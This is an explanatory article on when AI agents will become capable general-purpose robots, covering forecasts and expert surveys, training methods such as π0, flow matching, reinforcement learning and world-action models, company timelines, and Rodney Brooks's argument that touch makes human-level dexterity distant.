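# When AI Agents Will Become Capable Robots, and What That Would Make Possible

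## What it means for AI agents to become robots

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Most agents now in use are software agents, which act by using a computer. They write programs, search records, fill in forms and send messages, but they have to hand any physical part of a job to a person or a machine. An embodied agent senses and acts on the physical world through a robot body. The body can have any shape, such as a humanoid, an arm on a bench, a wheeled cart or a car.

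Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, but for most of that time the arms had little to do with AI, because engineers programmed their movements in advance. Companies now train robot foundation models, which learn from broad data covering many tasks or many robots, much as chatbots learn from text. Many people expect this work to produce robots about as capable at manual work as software agents are at computer work, but they disagree about when. Some expect general-purpose robots within a few years, others think human-level dexterity will take much longer, and still others expect robots to follow soon after AI can do most thinking work. They disagree partly because the terms are vague. "Capable robots" can mean a driverless taxi or a factory that builds more factories, and "within our lifetime" covers a longer period than it seems to.

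### One request, two kinds of agent

If someone asks an AI agent that is only software to clear the table after dinner, it needs a person to move the plates. It can look up whether the wine glasses are dishwasher-safe, or book a cleaner. If somebody in the room holds up a phone camera, it can also tell that person what to put where, which is a small case of AI-directed human labor.

An embodied agent first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras supply images of the table, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. The system must work out from these that one glass is half full and that the phone beside the bread is not rubbish. It then has to plan to empty the glass, carry the glasses before stacking the plates, and leave the phone alone. To carry out the plan, the robot uses a policy, a learned program that turns what it senses into its next movement many times a second. Finally,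 the robot has to correct its movements when something changes, such as when a plate slips or a guest reaches across for the salt.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes how Google splits this work between two models. One plans the task, searches the web when it needs to, and estimates progress. It passes each step in ordinary language to the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. In one example, a person asks the robot to sort rubbish into compost, recycling and trash, and the planning model looks up the local recycling rules before the robot moves anything. In another, the robot sorts laundry by color, and the VLA writes out its reasoning at several levels, from the rule (white clothes in the white bin) down to pulling a sweater closer so that it is easier to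 pick up. Software agents are already good at looking up rules, but getting hold of the sweater is new.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in the physical world. A software agent whose program crashes can restore the old version and try again as often as it needs to. If a robot drops a glass, the glass stays broken, and the robot now has a different and worse task.

### Machines that move but do not count

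A welding arm in a car plant is a robot, but it is not an embodied agent if it follows a script. Engineers program a path and the arm repeats it, so if the car door is ten centimeters out of place, the arm still welds at the original spot. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the typical industrial robot as having position sensors at every joint but little sensing of anything outside the arm, with cameras as an optional extra.

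Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, fails for a different reason. A surgical robot may move with great finesse, but the surgeon chooses the movements. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) accordingly places teleoperated surgical robots, along with early robotic vacuum cleaners, in the part of robotics that uses no AI. The distinction is less clear in practice. Developers typically gather training data for humanoids by having people teleoperate them, so the same machine may be teleoperated at one time and act on its own at another, and a video rarely shows which. Other robots run on their own until they get stuck and a person steps in. Engineers call this an intervention, and a robot that needs one every few minutes is close to being teleoperated.

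The Stanford Emerging Technology Review defines a robot as any engineered thing that senses and produces physical effects, including self-driving cars and drones. The main international robotics association, whose definition VerWey uses for adoption statistics, excludes both. Counts of the world's robots can therefore differ by whole industries, depending on the definition. A driverless car counts as an embodied agent in the sense used here because it senses, chooses and moves.

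### Five predictions under one name

Some robots already find their own way around. Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, and mobile robots cross warehouse floors all day. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which described possible worlds of 2030 to a panel of forecasters, treated robotaxis able to drive anywhere a person can as a sign of progress still to come. Humanoids lag well behind cars. VerWey wrote in February 2026 that they could finish a half marathon but struggled to get down a street by themselves. Skill at navigation is also weak evidence of skill at manipulation, which means handling objects by grasping, inserting, folding or using tools, because manipulation depends on contact with objects and a car should touch only the road.

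Robots that do one paid job exist too. Machines built to sort boxes or move pallets are among the best performers in the field. Figure says its humanoids have worked for a paying customer since December 2024 (The Robot Report, 2026). Bank of America analysts expect more such jobs, with robots unloading trucks around 2027 (Fortune, 2026). They cite a projection that warehouses, car plants and other manufacturing will hold 72% of all installed humanoids by then. But a robot's success at one job is weak evidence that it could do a similar one. VerWey judges that robots still do best at the discrete task engineers designed them for and fail when they have to adapt.

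A general household robot would have to enter an unfamiliar home and, when asked, clear the table, then fold the laundry, then find the cat's medicine. This requires generalization, meaning success with objects, places and tasks that were not in the training data, and ideally zero-shot success, without any training on that particular home. No such robot exists. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford University's latest AI Index, which implies a success rate (the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task) of about 12%. The Bank of America analysts expect household humanoids in the 2040s, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 74% chance that by 2030 there will be a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks and costs under $20,000. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because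 a robot could meet the Metaculus criteria for price and learning even if it dropped one plate in five.

Robots able to do nearly all physical work would go much further, doing plumbing, roofing, surgery, harvesting and the repair of other robots as skillfully as people do and at the same cost. VerWey gives a modest example of the flexibility this needs, a machine that can switch straight from working on a car assembly line to sorting a bucket of mismatched screws. He writes that even this remains aspirational, and it is only a small part of the manual work people do.

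The most far-reaching prediction is that robots and automated factories will build more of themselves. Robots would mine the ore, make the motors and chips, and assemble the next generation with little human labor. Nothing like this exists today. People who take the idea seriously call the result an industrial explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating growth in physical production, and they argue about its doubling time, the time it would take for the number of robots or factories to double. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the obstacle that robots can't be copied like software because they are physical objects. Even perfect software for household robots could at first run only on the suitable robots that already existed.

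It is tempting to read these predictions as rungs on a ladder, and I think that is mostly a mistake.

Self-expanding factories might come even if household robots never work well, because a factory can be built to suit its machines, with fixed lighting and known parts, and a family kitchen cannot. Good household robots could also exist for decades while people still run the mines and chip plants. Evidence for one prediction is therefore only weak evidence for another, and demonstrations are weaker evidence still. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) warns that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in deployment.

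### How long is a lifetime?

People often say that capable robots will come "within the lifetime of people alive today". A life table shows how long that could be. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the American death rates of 2024 at every age to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. Of these, 96,428 reach 40 and 25,811 reach 90, so a 40-year-old has a 27% chance of reaching 90 (25,811 divided by 96,428). The same calculation, counted from 2026, gives the following.

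| Age in 2026 | Average years left | Average year reached | Chance of reaching 90 | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | about 2086 | 26% (in 2096) | 2.1% (in 2106) |
| 40 | 41.0 | 2067 | 27% (in 2076) | 2.2% (in 2086) |
| 60 | 23.6 | about 2050 | 29% (in 2056) | 2.4% (in 2066) |

These figures are probably too low, because the method assumes death rates will stay at their 2024 level. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) allows for falling death rates, and projects that girls born in the UK in 2024 will live to 90.2 on average, or until about 2114, and boys to 86.9, or until about 2111. Pensions Age's *More UK children projected to live beyond 100 as longevity pressures mount* reports that, on the same projections, 19.1% of those girls and 12% of the boys will reach 100, in 2124.

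The prediction that household robots will arrive within the lifetime of people alive today would be correct whether they arrived in 2030 or 2110, so people who expect robots in three years and people who expect them in sixty can both agree with it. The prediction is more informative if it specifies an age. If household humanoids arrive in the 2040s, the average person who is 60 today will live to see them but may not get many years of use out of them.

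### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. The idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

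Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Animals have been refining sight, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup feels effortless because our brains are so well adapted to it, while algebra feels hard because we do it with abilities that evolved for something else. This explains fairly well why human intuitions about difficulty mislead, but not how hard grasping is for a machine that learns in some other way.

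Physical skills are also hard to program because people cannot explain how they perform them. Nobody can write down the finger pressures that keep a wet glass from slipping, which was a severe problem for programmers who wrote rules by hand. Robots can learn from examples instead, but far fewer examples exist for physical tasks than for language. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one of Meta's language models with about a million episodes in the largest robot dataset it lists. An episode is a full recording of one attempt at a task, so the units differ, but no plausible conversion closes the gap. The text was already on the internet, while somebody has to record touch and precise motion, which is slow and somewhat expensive. Simulated data is an alternative, but simulation often fails to reproduce the mess of real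 places.

Hardware also slows progress. Batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software, VerWey notes, and industrial robots that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with soft, stretchy cloth. Physical practice is slow too. A computer can check a proof or test a program over and over, quickly and with little risk, but a robot practicing at a real table needs minutes for each attempt and may break dishes.

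Much of the dispute over timing is about which of these reasons matters most. If the main problem is a shortage of data, money might fix it in a few years, but if the problem is hands and motors, better learning methods will help less.

### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey on the subject dates from the fall of 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. Each respondent estimated dates for only a few milestones, so each milestone received about 250 estimates. The combined forecast gave at least an even chance that within ten years a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, and that a robot without specialized hardware could assemble any LEGO set from its instructions. It put wiring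 a new house 17 years away, in 2040, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 24 years ahead of that forecast, while electricians still wire the houses. The researchers had in effect expected the reverse of Moravec's paradox. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the computer and mathematical category, and no building trade appears among their top five categories. Their mistake about the order of events is a reason to distrust their dates for physical work, which could be too early as well as too late.

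Their answers on complete automation depended heavily on which question they were asked. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance, with the number of answers in brackets.

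| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one of their suggestions is that respondents may have considered physical handling when they thought about occupations and forgotten it when they thought about tasks. If so, the gap would be a rough measure of how long respondents expected robot bodies to take. However, respondents also placed mathematicians among the last occupations to be automated, which they would be unlikely to do if physical handling were their main concern.

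The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked for the probability that every task would be automated by fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year when fixed probabilities would be reached put it 17 years away. The earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and put full automation of labor 122 years away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018 that asked instead about shares of paid human tasks. The median answers were 25 years for a 50% chance of automating 90% of them and 50 years for 99%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that pools tasks and occupations, puts the median expert's probability of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The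 middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

In a smaller study of domestic work, researchers at Oxford and at Ochanomizu University in Japan consulted 65 AI experts, who expected 39% of domestic tasks to be automated within ten years, as LS:N Global's *Daily Signals 22.03.2023* (2023) reported. According to CORDIS, the EU's research news service, they expected automation of 44% of housework and 28% of care work, with the highest estimate for grocery shopping (59%) and the lowest for physical childcare (21%). Households can already avoid grocery shopping trips by ordering online, without a home robot. Most experts who doubted that care would be automated gave social reasons, such as whether parents would accept it, so the low figure for childcare only partly reflects what they expected robots to be able to do.

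Newer panels have better-defined questions, but their main forecasts mostly concern non-physical work. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined to cover only non-physical tasks, exists. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The 2023 survey gave an earlier date, 2047, for all tasks, including physical ones. The two dates cannot show that expectations moved later, because different people answered and the newer question requires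 a majority of the panel to agree.

Karger and colleagues did include robots in their survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public which of three scenarios would best match AI's capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid one, they can help in any home or factory in the world. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, while superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. These percentages are not forecasts for robots alone, because each scenario also covers research, programming and writing. An economist who expected great advances in software and none in robotics could reasonably have chosen the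 moderate scenario. The survey also had no scenario below the slow one, so respondents who doubted that any robot would unload a dishwasher by 2030 could not say so.

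## The view that general-purpose robots are a few years away

Most of the people who expect general-purpose robots within a few years are building them. Tesla, Figure and 1X make humanoids, and Physical Intelligence makes models to run other firms' robots. All of them have a financial stake in the answer, which is a reason for caution. The developers think broad training now works for movement as it did for language, where training on text did what decades of rules written by engineers never could.

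### Why the developers blame software

In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence describes how approaches to robot control have changed. Sequoia is an investor in the company. Engineers first tried to write code for every situation a robot might meet, but there were too many. They also split the problem into perception, planning and control, and later trained a separate network for each part. That worked better, but the handovers between the parts kept failing. For example, a perception module might output only a glass's position, when the planner also needs the fact that it is half full. Researchers then trained a single network to go straight from camera images to movements. It needed enormous amounts of data and still lacked common sense, because no robot can experience everything firsthand. The current approach starts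 from a model that has already learned about the world from the internet.

Hausman argues that software is the bottleneck because robots could already clean an entire house more than a decade ago when a person operated them remotely. The motors and grippers were good enough, but the robots lacked the intelligence to do the work on their own.

This argument shows that even simple grippers can do far more than current policies get out of them, but not that the hardware can work as fast as a person or last for years. Plumbing a house is also much harder than tidying one. Tesla's managers are more concerned about hardware. In October 2026 they told analysts that the hand was still the hardest part of the Optimus humanoid to get right, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*.

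### The recipe, using π0 as the example

Physical Intelligence released π0 ("pi zero") in October 2024, and many later VLAs follow its design. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built π0 from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. The vision-language model had 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Such a model can tell a napkin from a plate and work out which is trash, but it cannot move either one.

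To produce movement, the team added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert. It takes in the robot's joint angles and draws on what the larger network has computed from the instruction and two or three camera images. It then outputs the next 50 movements together as a "chunk". At 50 movements a second, a chunk covers one second, so the larger network does not have to run again for each movement.

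Training starts with imitation. People teleoperate robots through a task, and the model learns to output the operator's next movements from the camera images at that moment. Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot setups. Laundry made up a lot of the data, so they weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counts only about seven times as much. Robots also have different numbers of joints, so the team described every movement with 18 numbers and filled the unused ones with zeros.

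After this broad stage, the robot is fine-tuned on careful examples of one job. The easiest jobs needed about 5 hours of examples and the hardest needed 100 or more. Black and colleagues explain that a robot needs both stages. Careful examples contain almost no mistakes, so a robot trained only on them would never learn to recover from one, while a robot trained only on the messier broad data would learn to recover but not to work fluently.

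Without any fine-tuning, π0 was close to perfect at folding a flattened T-shirt and at an easy version of clearing a table, in ten attempts at each. It easily beat two earlier models that the team had retrained on the same data. It is less clear whether knowledge from the web was responsible. A version without that knowledge followed instructions much less well, but it was also smaller, with 470 million parameters compared with π0's 3.3 billion, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects. This uncertainty weakens the analogy with language models, because using knowledge from the web is a large part of what the two approaches have in common.

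### Flow matching

Imitation runs into a problem when people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the operators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network that outputs its single best guess would average the two and knock the bottle over.

Flow matching, which π0 uses to generate movements, gets around this by starting from random noise and turning it into a plausible movement step by step. In training, the computer takes a real chunk of movements, A, and an equally long list of random numbers, ε. For π0 that means 50 movements of 18 numbers each, or 900 numbers. It mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

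x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the real movement. The network receives the mixture x and the observation o (the images, the instruction and the joint angles), and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the real movement, which is A − ε. Training adjusts the network's output, v, to make the average squared error as small as possible:

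error = ‖v(x, o) − (A − ε)‖²

(The paper prints this target with the sign reversed, but only A − ε fits its own rule for generating movements.) When the robot is working there is no A to copy. The computer draws fresh noise and takes ten small steps, each time adding a tenth of the direction that the network gives:

new x = x + 0.1 × v(x, o)

If the operator turned a single joint by 10 degrees and the noise was −2, the direction is 10 − (−2) = 12. Each step adds 1.2, so after ten steps −2 has become 10.

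In the bottle case, many examples could have produced the same mixture, and the network learns their average direction. At first that average points between left and right. Over later steps the mixture drifts toward one side, examples from the other side become unlikely, and the arm's path settles on that side. Different noise can send the arm around the other side, but either way its movement ends up close to one an operator actually made.

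### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot that only imitates can be no better than the people it copies, and small errors put it in positions the examples never covered. More examples don't necessarily help. Hausman says that when his team kept collecting data the same way, performance stopped improving.

Reinforcement learning, which means training on the results of the robot's own attempts, is the developers' way past this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does it. The robot tries the task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over partway through to correct a mistake. A separate network, called the value function, learns from all these attempts to predict how many time steps remain until the job is done, with failures counted as very long. The team can then score any stretch of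 an attempt by its "advantage":

advantage = steps expected before − steps used − steps expected after

Say the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts it needs 400 more steps. The robot spends 50 steps fitting the coffee holder into the machine, and the prediction falls to 320. The advantage is 400 − 50 − 320 = 30, so those steps went better than expected. If the robot had dropped the holder during those 50 steps and the prediction had risen to 600, the advantage would have been −250.

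Each stretch gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its score passes a threshold for that task. Human corrections always get the positive label. The policy then trains on all the labeled data, including the failures. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always set to positive. This method is appealing because the model can learn what to avoid from bad attempts.

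Successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but a robot that made one drink every 200 seconds (the test's time limit) and failed one time in ten would spoil about 23 drinks in that time.

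The amount of practice was modest. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to step in. The human time required is more of a worry, because people still had to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset everything between tries. Amin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Fast and slow networks

Large models have broad knowledge but run slowly, and robot hands need quick corrections. If the model controlling a robot updates its commands eight times a second, a hand moving at one meter per second travels 12.5 centimeters between updates, far enough to hit a glass. At 200 updates a second, it travels half a centimeter.

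Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, deals with this by running two networks at different speeds. The slow one interprets the scene and the instruction and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes what to do. The fast one combines the latest list with fresh camera images to move the upper body, including individual fingers. It produces about 25 outputs for each update from the slow network, so it always works from slightly old guidance. Figure built the same delay into training so that the fast network would learn to handle it.

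Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes a third, even faster network for balance. The parameter counts in the top two rows come from the original Helix.

| Network | Job | Parameters | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction | 7 billion | 7 to 9 |
| System 1 | Turns images and guidance into target positions for the joints | 80 million | 200 |
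| System 0 (Helix 02 only) | Keeps balance and drives the joints | 10 million | 1,000 |

Balance needed its own network because arms and legs affect each other. When a humanoid lifts a pan, its weight shifts, and when it steps forward, its reach changes. System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, training in over 200,000 simulated environments at once. The trained network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

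Simulation works for balance partly because engineers only have to model the robot's own body. For manipulation, Hausman points out, they would also have to model every object the robot might touch and how each one would react. His colleague Tobi Springenberg gives an example of a problem nobody would have thought to put in a simulator. During a job folding chocolate boxes, a new shipment of cardboard arrived with poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot ended up with two boxes on the table.

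Figure trained the original Helix on only about 500 hours of teleoperated examples, and says the robots then picked up thousands of household objects they had never handled. The main demonstration of Helix 02 is a four-minute video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 separate actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. Figure says no person intervened, but it does not give a success rate for either result. Hausman, whose own company also posts videos, warns that developers can keep filming until they get a perfect take. The video is good evidence that the layered design can carry out a long task, but it does not show how often the design succeeds.

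### World-action models

VLAs get most of their knowledge from still images with text. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that this is why a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift but fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data didn't include that skill. The VLA recognizes Swift and has learned to move cans. It also has information about what a shoelace is, but very little about how a knot comes loose, which videos often show.

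A world-action model therefore starts from a model that has learned to generate video. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, put the difference simply. A VLA outputs only movements, while a world-action model combines choosing movements with predicting what the robot will observe next. Ye and colleagues split the job into two probabilities:

P(video, movements | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(movements | past, video)

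The first term on the right concerns how the scene would look as the robot carried out the instruction, and the second concerns which movements would produce that change, a problem known as inverse dynamics. This split is appealing because a model can learn the first term from ordinary footage of people, which is plentiful, and needs scarce robot data mainly for the second.

Designs vary in how closely they connect video prediction with movement. Some generate a complete video and then work out the movements from it. Others save time by using the video model's internal calculations without finishing the video. Still others generate video and movements together, or use video prediction only as an extra training exercise.

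In January, 1X (2026) described a system for its home robot NEO that generates a complete video before extracting the robot's movements from it. The company adapted a video model with 900 hours of first-person footage of people and 70 hours of robot data, and trained another model on 400 hours of robot data to extract the movements. NEO could attempt jobs that were missing from its robot data, such as ironing a shirt, but it failed at pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face. The system is also slow. It needs 11 seconds of computing on several processors to produce 5 seconds of video, plus another second to extract the movements, and someone could easily move an object before the robot acts. When 1X had the system generate eight videos of pulling out a tissue and used the best one, success rose from 30% to 45%.

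Ye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built DreamZero, a model that generates video and movements together. A simple version needed 5.7 seconds for each chunk of movements. They cut this to 0.15 seconds, mostly through software and a change in training, so the robot gets about seven new chunks a second. That speed depends on powerful data-center chips, whereas Helix runs on processors inside the robot. After each chunk, DreamZero replaces its predicted images with real ones from the cameras, which stops errors in the video from building up.

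The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperated data from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants, then tested it in a new place with new objects. On tasks from its training data, it made 62.2% of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA the team trained on the same data. On ten tasks not in that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs often just reached for an object and tried to grab it, whatever the instruction.

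These scores give credit for half-finished work. In a separate test of unfamiliar tasks on a single robot arm, DreamZero made 49% of the possible progress but completed the whole task only 22.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for the two VLAs. Some of that gap may come from size, since DreamZero is several times larger than the VLA π0.5, and Ye and colleagues found that larger video models make better policies. In NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a researcher who favors world-action models calls the reasons for preferring them hypotheses, because nobody has yet run clean matched comparisons, and he expects a hybrid to win. He also asked Google's Veo 3.1 video model to show a robot arm pressing down a toaster lever. The motion was smooth, but the arm's two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand.

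The most useful finding about timing is probably why DreamZero fails. Most of its mistakes came from the video it generated, and the robot then accurately carried out the wrong plan. If that holds generally, robots would improve whenever video models did, and many companies are improving video models for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Promised dates and what followed

Tesla has made the boldest promises. It introduced Optimus in 2021 with a dancer in a robot suit on stage, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would stop making two of its car models and use their factory lines to build the robot, according to The Hans India's *Tesla Accelerates Optimus Robot Rollout*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reported that production on those lines had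 begun by October, though Musk warned investors that output would grow slowly.

1X launched NEO in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a Wall Street Journal reporter who spent a day with the robot that month did not see it complete any task on its own, because a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. When 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April, the finished robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home testing. In July, Mielnik (2026) still expected remote operators to control NEO when it first reached homes (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, in Polish).

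Researchers tend to be more guarded than chief executives, but some give dates. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run a household on their own. In Patel's published transcript, Levine also calls his company's current work "the very, very early beginning".

| Who and when | What they expected | What had happened by late 2026 | Source |
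|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2025 | 10,000 Optimus robots built in 2025 | Musk counted "several hundred" in January 2026 | IBTimes Australia |
| Physical Intelligence, at the start | About five years to a first useful commercial deployment | Deployed in 2025, within about two years | Sequoia Capital |
| Levine, September 2025 | Robots run households unaided by 2030 (median estimate) | Not yet due | Patel |
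| Musk, January 2026 | Mass production of Optimus before the end of 2026 | Production started, with no count published | The Hans India, Tesla Mag |
| Musk, January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public by the end of 2027 | First deliveries, to businesses, now expected toward the end of 2027 | The Hans India, Tesla Mag |
| 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich | NEO does most tasks by itself in 2026, if not very well at first | In July, a report expected remote control at first | SlashGear, Mielnik |
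| Musk, October 2026 | 20,000 Optimus robots a week, after "at least a year, perhaps a little more" | Not yet due | Tesla Mag |

Tesla's record is poor. It built less than a tenth of the robots that Musk promised for 2025, and the date given in January 2026 for public sale looks doubtful if the first businesses will get their robots only at the end of 2027. Physical Intelligence made the opposite error, expecting useful robots to take longer than they did. That deserves some weight, although the company itself decided what counted as useful and judged the robots on one job at a time.

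The dates are also for different milestones. Most of Musk's are for building and shipping robots, and a company could meet all of these with robots that do very little. Only Levine and Børnich say much in their forecasts about what a robot will do on its own.

### What has to go right

For the optimists to be right, robots must be able to apply their skills in new homes and new jobs. Hausman says diverse data is the only known way to achieve this, and robots running his company's π0.5 model could already do simple cleaning, though imperfectly, in homes they had never entered. He expects most future data to come from robots at work, because a robot that earns more than it costs to run makes money while it collects data. That data would improve the models, allowing robots to do more jobs and collect more data.

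This loop is the main reason to expect fast progress, but it works only if data from one job helps with another. A thousand robots folding chocolate boxes will mostly learn how to fold chocolate boxes. When Springenberg's team found that their espresso robot was pressing the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, about 30 to 50 corrected attempts fixed the problem. Springenberg said this did not make the model any better at folding boxes, though he expects more transfer between similar motions as the models grow. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users in October 2026 and invites them to upload data and fine-tune the models for their own robots, so customers can still expect to supply examples for many jobs.

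Reliability also has to rise a great deal, because errors compound over a long task. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher video succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the job only 54% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to get each action right about 99.9% of the time, or notice its mistakes and fix them. This is why the developers care so much about recovery, and why reinforcement learning matters more to their case than another impressive demonstration.

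Finally, the robots have to be cheap, including the wages of the people who help operate them. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. If a remote operator cost $20 an hour, the monthly fee would cover about 25 hours of help, or less than an hour a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. At that price, the business works only if NEO soon does most of the chores by itself.

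## The view that human-level dexterity will take much longer

The developers' plan depends on robots learning to use their hands mainly from camera recordings. Rodney Brooks thinks they can't, because people rely so much on touch when they use their hands. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He started working on humanoids at MIT in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of upper-body humanoids, many of them to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the argument. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years.

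### The argument from touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks writes that makers promise humanoids that can do a person's job without changes to the workplace. Such robots would have to handle objects about as well as a person does, and he calls the idea that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Researchers have worked on robot hands since 1961, when an MIT student got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industrial work.

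The developers hope to get around this history by training robots on data, an approach that Brooks agrees succeeded spectacularly with speech, images and text. But he argues that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the learning system. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into bands of frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to fit more calls onto a wire. The image networks that took over computer vision in 2012 look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented so that others could read their words elsewhere and later.

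People can record a song and play it back for someone else, but they have no established way to do this with the feel of a wet glass. Developers therefore have neither a large stock of touch recordings nor an agreed format for making them.

Brooks then describes how much information a hand collects. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can grip harder before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles measure stretch and force. A soft-robotics researcher at Oxford writes in Superinteressante's *A ciência do toque humano* (in Portuguese) that covering a robot in pressure sensors would not give it a human sense of touch, because people press, slide and adjust their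 fingers to find things out. Engineers can sometimes imitate a fingertip, but imitating a whole soft body is much harder.

Most training data contains no information about touch. When Brooks wrote, Figure had just announced that it would teach robots from first-person video of people, and Tesla was reportedly having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing jobs such as folding T-shirts. He was more impressed by a device from MIT, a kind of glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces at its joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. Brooks says even this device is a long way from capturing what a person feels.

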